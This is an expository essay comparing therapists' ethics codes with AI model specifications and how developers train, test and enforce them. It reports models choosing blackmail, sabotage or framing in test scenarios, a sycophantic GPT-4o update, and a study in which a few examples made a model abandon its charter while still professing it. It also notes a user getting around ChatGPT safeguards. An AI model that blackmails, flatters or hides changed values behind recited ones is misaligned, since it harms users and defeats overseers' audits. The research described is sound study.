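Students risk nothing by saying on a questionnaire that they would do what they should, but a practising therapist who reports a colleague could lose a friend and a source of referrals. The 26% to 37% of clinicians who admitted they would do less than they should may therefore be an underestimate. However, clinicians have more standing than students and may find it easier to confront a colleague, so results from trainees could be too pessimistic.

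A more basic limitation of vignettes is that describing a case and asking what to do tells participants that something is wrong. A therapist who keeps agreeing with a real client's false belief may never see it as an ethical problem, and so has no reason to consult the code. The studies here are mainly about reporting misconduct, cheating, lying and other fairly recognisable choices. None tested whether a code makes someone better at ordinary therapy, where much of the harm that never reaches a board may occur.

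A code may also affect therapists more than it affects software developers. Only 39 of the 105 professional developers in McNamara and colleagues' experiment knew that the ACM had a code. Therapists usually study theirs. In Piette's sample, 79% had taken a formal ethics class, and 86% had discussed ethics in other courses. If the code had already shaped their judgement, an experiment that showed it to them again would find little effect and wrongly suggest that the code was useless.

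An effect that builds up over years of training is difficult to measure, since no programme could ethically train half its students without the code. Researchers could instead compare states that adopt a new rule at different times. For example, when the American Counseling Association extended its ban on sex with former clients from two years to five, they could have surveyed counselors and clients in states that adopted the change early and late. Enforcement would still complicate the comparison, because a state that adopts a rule usually lets its board punish people for breaking it.

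Training can also work against a code. *The opioid‐impaired provider* uses the term "hidden curriculum" for what medical trainees learn from watching senior staff. A student may be taught in class to treat patients with empathy and then hear a supervisor disparage patients who use drugs. Therapists also learn much of their work from supervisors, so a trainee could know the code well and still adopt the supervisor's habits.

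## How a written specification shapes an AI model

A trainee therapist can know the ethics code and still copy a supervisor who ignores it. Developers have similarly found that a language model trained to recite its specification accurately can still learn to behave differently from a small number of bad examples. The effect of a written rule therefore depends on how the developer uses it in training and on who checks the result.

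### From a rule to a reply

In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule against over-validation to its Model Spec, under which a model should avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs" that might relate to mental distress. If a user writes that the neighbours are sending messages through the wall, several things have to happen before the rule affects the model's reply.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the specification, and staff from across the company approve the final version. OpenAI tries to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of current models, so the published text is partly a target.

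A sentence about ungrounded beliefs is too general to train on, so OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in such conversations and reviewed them with clinicians. A good reply to this user might acknowledge that the experience sounds frightening, avoid agreeing that it is happening, and suggest talking to a doctor or someone they trust, while a bad reply might offer to decode the messages.

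The developer can then train the model to imitate good replies, adjusting its parameters to make such replies more likely. The developer can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies, a grader scores each one, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader is often another language model with the rule in its instructions. If the grader gives 2 out of 7 to replies that decode the messages and 7 to replies that calm the user, thousands of rounds should make decoding rare. With either method, the written rule need not appear in the user's conversation, because training has already changed the model. OpenAI doesn't publish the mix of methods it used for this rule.

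The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the test results for all three subjects in the October update. Besides the large gain for psychosis and mania, compliance rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. More than 170 experts contributed to the update, and outside experts reviewed over 1,800 replies. But OpenAI found that the experts agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the answers counted as correct were a matter of opinion.

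If the model breaks a rule, OpenAI can retrain the model, or decide that the rule was badly written and change the rule instead. The company describes doing either to make the model's behavior and the rules match. A therapist who breaks a rule can't normally have it rewritten to match what they did.

### What the two documents ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) gives each rule a level of authority. Users and the companies that build apps on OpenAI's models can override many of the defaults, such as the tone of a reply, but not the "root" rules, which are mostly prohibitions.

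Anthropic relies more on judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values the company wants its model Claude to have, and ask Claude to behave like a conscientious professional. The table compares the two documents on the subjects that matter most for an AI counselor.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania" | Point to emergency services or give basic safety information "in situations that involve a risk to human life" |
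| Delusion | The same rule: acknowledge the feeling without affirming the belief | A general duty to give honest opinions "rather than telling people what they want to hear" |
| Dependence | "Respect real-world ties", a rule against encouraging isolation or reliance on the model | Offer emotional support, but care whether the person has other "sources of support in their life" |
| Professional advice | "Provide information without giving regulated advice" (February 2025) | Know the limits of one's expertise, and follow any guidelines from Anthropic |

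Anthropic requires Claude to mention emergency services even when it can't go into more detail, as TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude's 'Constitution,' and hints at chatbot consciousness* notes. The company that runs an app cannot switch this requirement off. A user can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when discussing personal problems, provided there is no sign of risk. That request is reasonable from someone who already has a therapist, but Claude then has to judge whether there is any such sign.

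The constitution doesn't contain all of Anthropic's rules for Claude. *Claude's new constitution* explains that Anthropic may also give Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, and that these should never conflict with the constitution. Shany complains in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the section on these guidelines is brief and abstract. One of the section's few examples is clarifying "where to draw lines on medical, legal, or psychological advice". The constitution doesn't specify those lines, whereas a client can look up what a psychologist may not do.

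### OpenAI's wording on suicide

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024) presented the first version of the spec as a draft. One rule in the draft, about dangerous information, covered both self-harm and chemical and nuclear weapons. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the draft, argued for splitting that rule in two.

Under separate guidance for conversations about mental health, the model was to help the user feel heard, provide information about support, and "not change or quit the conversation". OpenAI included a sample answer to avoid, in which the model told a suicidal user that it couldn't provide the help they needed and that they should talk to a professional or a trusted person. A psychologist in the study by Iftikhar and colleagues called an almost identical reply "absolutely unethical".

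OpenAI made major revisions to its Model Spec in February 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* emphasised intellectual freedom and described the new version as covering every reason for the model to refuse a request. The new version gave self-harm its own rule, in a group about taking extra care in risky situations, and included separate rules on mental health discussions and regulated advice. The blogger thezvi goes through the rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The October 2025 version extended the self-harm rule to delusions and mania and added the rule on real-world ties.

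In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, including extra care with self-harm, romantic roleplay and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*. The August 2026 revision clarified how models should relate to teenagers and respond to false premises. The summary of that revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to the self-harm rule for adults.

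The parents of Adam Raine cite these changes in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Adam, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August and amended their complaint in October to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules twice. They say OpenAI's earlier guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 the company replaced this rule with an instruction to keep the conversation going. They also say that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead asked the model to take care.

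In its November 2025 court reply, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had got around its safety measures, and that he had broken its terms of use, which bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid using it for self-harm. It also said that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT. None of these points explains why OpenAI changed the wording.

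The family's reading of the changes is only partly convincing. Suicide was moved out of the list of disallowed content, but the February version still prohibited encouraging self-harm. Clinicians also have good reasons to want a model to keep talking, since a refusal can feel like another rejection. A model can keep talking to a suicidal teenager without helping him plan to harm himself. But it may learn the instruction to keep talking better than it learns when to push back.

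The published wording also can't show what ChatGPT had learned. OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind the text and can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. To connect a changed sentence with ChatGPT's replies to Adam, the family would probably need OpenAI's internal training examples and instructions to graders. The length of the conversations may matter too, because OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training can degrade in long exchanges, which a change of wording would not explain.

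### Older and newer training methods

Anthropic described the first widely known method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Researchers gave a model a short list of principles written by people, had it criticise and rewrite its own answers to follow them, and then trained it on the rewritten answers. They next used reinforcement learning, with AI doing most of the grading. A model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better, and those choices guided the training.

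OpenAI's 2024 method, deliberative alignment, applies to models that reason in writing before they answer. The researchers gave a model the relevant safety rules and had it consult them while reasoning about a request. They then trained the model on the best answers with the rules removed, so that it learned to recall the rules unprompted. Next came reinforcement learning, in which a grader that could see the rules scored the model's answers. In 2026, OpenAI still considered the technique helpful, but not a complete solution.

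Anthropic now also trains on documents about the constitution, before reinforcement learning and most of the training on sample conversations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes using language models to write many articles about Claude's values, along with stories in which an AI behaves well. Many of the stories show a character setting boundaries, handling self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation, which are useful skills for a counselor. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. It also uses the constitution to rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

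In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded a model for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted despite attempts to manipulate it. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* calls this fundamentally different from Anthropic's method. The results suggest that a developer can teach a model broadly good behaviour by rewarding it in scenarios, without first training it on a long document about its character.

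### Separating the text from the examples

Developers who train a model on a specification usually add thousands of examples at the same time, so good behavior afterward doesn't prove that the text helped. A few experiments have tried to separate the effect of the text from that of the examples.

Kutasov and colleagues tested models in invented situations where they could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 very similar situations in which the AI behaved properly, and the rate fell only to 15%. When the AI's replies in the training data also explained the ethical reasons for behaving properly, the rate fell to about 3%.

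A smaller and very different set of examples worked as well. In these, a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice in line with the constitution. The full method brought the rate down to about 1%, compared with 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. This is fairly good evidence that the text matters, since the type of situation stayed the same. But the rewriting may also have made the advice more thoughtful in ways that had little to do with the constitution. Comparing it with rewriting under a generic instruction to "be more careful" would help settle this.

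In another test, training on articles about the constitution combined with positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers aren't sure which features of the stories were necessary, and any stories about kind AIs might have had the same effect.

The most direct test of a written code comes from Baines, Bostock and colleagues' *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained one version of a model on documents about AIs that follow a charter with rules on which crew should get the work, and another on documents about AIs that choose the cheapest crew. They then trained both on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples alone couldn't teach a model whether to follow the charter or minimize cost.

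The documents made a large difference here. When the researchers tested the models on cases where following the charter meant not choosing the cheapest crew, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, while the other model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that they favoured price over the charter. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it had trained on about 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents about the charter. It could still recite the charter, and its answers about its values favoured rules over profit about as often as before. An auditor who only asked about its values would have missed the change. The students in Bernard and Jara's experiment, by contrast, said they would do less than they knew the code required.

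The models also had difficulty learning rules without examples. In another version, the final training examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The models learned those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised adherence from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The benefit shrank when the researchers also removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions.

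For an AI counselor, this suggests that a written rule about delusions is much more likely to work if the training includes conversations with deluded users, and that a few hundred examples that reward agreement could undo the rule's effect. Both points are extrapolated from experiments about an imaginary shipping business. Baines and colleagues mostly trained only one model per condition, and they expect leading developers to have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

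Researchers disagree about how long the effect of training on documents lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect survived reinforcement learning and even combined well with it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and did not carry over to realistic conversations. The two teams used different models and documents, so both results could be right, but neither team tested counseling.

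### How often models follow their specifications

*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. A language model wrote prompts to test individual statements in the specifications, and language models judged whether each answer complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% and GPT-4.1 scored 79%, with a lower score on regulated advice. Both models are now old.

Some failures come from the specification itself. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of 12 leading models to more than 300,000 scenarios in which they had to favour one value over another. Where the models disagreed most, they violated their specification 5 to 13 times as often. The researchers traced the problems to contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and rules too coarse to separate a good answer from a mediocre one.

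Warmth and honesty conflict in the case of the user who reports messages in the wall, because a warm reply might accept what the user says and an honest one would not. OpenAI's general rule is that politeness does not justify even a white lie if it would be against the user's interest. The model must still decide how firmly to disagree with someone who is frightened.

The most recent figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which tested six of the company's models on 596 prompts covering every part of the Model Spec that applies to text conversations.

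| Model | Replies that complied with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Adherence clearly improved after GPT-4o, though part of the gain is because the older models were trained on older versions of the rules. The newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored two points lower than GPT-5 Thinking, but with 596 prompts a gap that small could easily be chance. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers, including its own, which it scored highest. It used a short guide to each prompt that researchers had checked, which should limit any bias toward its own answers but doesn't rule it out.

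The prompts describe simple, everyday situations, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Breaking a formatting rule counts as much as encouraging a delusion. So a score of 87% doesn't mean that a suicidal user has an 87% chance of a proper reply. OpenAI's separate mental health tests are a better guide, and some of its later models did worse on them than earlier ones.

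### Is training a form of enforcement?

One view is that a model specification shouldn't be compared with an unenforced human code, because training enforces the specification. During reinforcement learning, a grader can score every reply, and every low score has a consequence. Licensing boards detect much less, since clients seldom report even sexual misconduct. If the certainty of detection matters more than the severity of punishment, a trained model is under much stricter control than any therapist.

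Training a model on a code of ethics differs from merely publishing one. McNamara and colleagues showed software developers a short code once, whereas a model may be trained on thousands of graded answers. But training resembles education more than deterrence, since it changes what the model tends to do, and nothing suggests that a model behaves well because it fears a low score from a board. Training also largely stops at release. If the model then confirms a user's delusion that the neighbours are sending messages, its developer may never find out.

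Training also enforces the grader's preferences, which may differ from the written rule. In February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy. Two months later, with that rule still in place, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company had to withdraw it within days. Training had begun to reward sycophancy. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

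Kutasov and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Selecting training examples with the model Anthropic used to score answers gave worse results than selecting them with a simple check for misconduct. They think the model's scores were a poor measure of good behaviour in those situations.

The opposing view is that nobody outside the company enforces anything. The developer writes the rule, trains the grader, chooses the tests and decides whether to release the model. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the other results looked good. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 Sol after its own tests found more breaches of the self-harm policy. Few people would agree that a clinic needed no licensing board if it wrote its own ethics code, graded its own therapists and chose which grades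 to publish.

The developer's interests can also influence the rules. One of the three goals OpenAI lists for the Model Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. This goal can benefit users, since a user's suicide would damage the company's reputation, but it could also encourage cautious refusals that leave distressed people without support.

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that outsiders often can't tell whether a model follows its specification. Some behaviours have no published test, and users may not notice that a model has manipulated them. Chan wants developers to report test results for each rule, measure adherence after release and publish serious violations. They could also make one employee responsible for adherence and say when staff may blow the whistle. These measures wouldn't enforce the specification, and Chan points out that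 a developer under pressure to show high adherence might make its rules vaguer or leave out the difficult ones.

Regulators and courts also have some influence over AI companies. Chan notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to submit their specifications to regulators, and probably to document adherence where a rule relates to a systemic risk, such as harmful manipulation. Courts can award damages, as the Raine family hopes. But a regulator can accept a specification that is weak on counseling, and a court usually acts after somebody has been hurt.

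The two views are mostly about different targets, the model and its developer. Training enforces rules on the model, sometimes more thoroughly than any board could, but it doesn't make the developer choose good rules, grade compliance honestly or hold back a model that fails. A therapist's employer can train and supervise staff in much the same way, and the state still gives a licensing board power over the therapist.

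### Rules that are easy to grade

If training enforces whatever the grader rewards, models may learn bright-line rules better than rules that require judgement. A grader can easily tell whether a model claimed to hold a licence, but will find it harder to tell whether the model challenged a false belief gently enough to keep the user talking and firmly enough to have an effect.

Direct evidence supports parts of this argument. OpenAI's clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of the replies they compared, so a grader trained on their opinions would receive inconsistent signals. The stress tests linked breaches to conflicts between values. In the Chinese benchmark by Wang and colleagues, models did better on confidentiality and professional boundaries than on consent and crises. Chan also considers a flat ban easier to assess than a balance between two principles, though that doesn't necessarily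 make it easier to learn.

Other evidence suggests that models can learn more than simple prohibitions. In OpenAI's October 2025 update, compliance was higher for emotional reliance, which seems to require a lot of judgement, than for suicide and self-harm. In the Model Spec Evals, GPT-5 Thinking's biggest lead over GPT-4o, almost 30 percentage points, was in the section on doing the best work, which isn't a list of bright-line rules. These gaps may reflect differences in how difficult the tests were.

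Making a rule easy to grade also doesn't ensure that models will follow it. Every clause of the shipping charter was a plain rule that a computer could check, but the models still followed two clauses poorly when the final training included no examples.

It is plausible that models learn easily graded rules better, but none of these studies tested this directly. To test it, researchers could train some copies of a model on a rule against claiming a licence and others on a rule against affirming delusions, using the same number of examples for each. Clinicians would have to grade the conversations about delusions, because an AI grader might make the same mistakes as the model.
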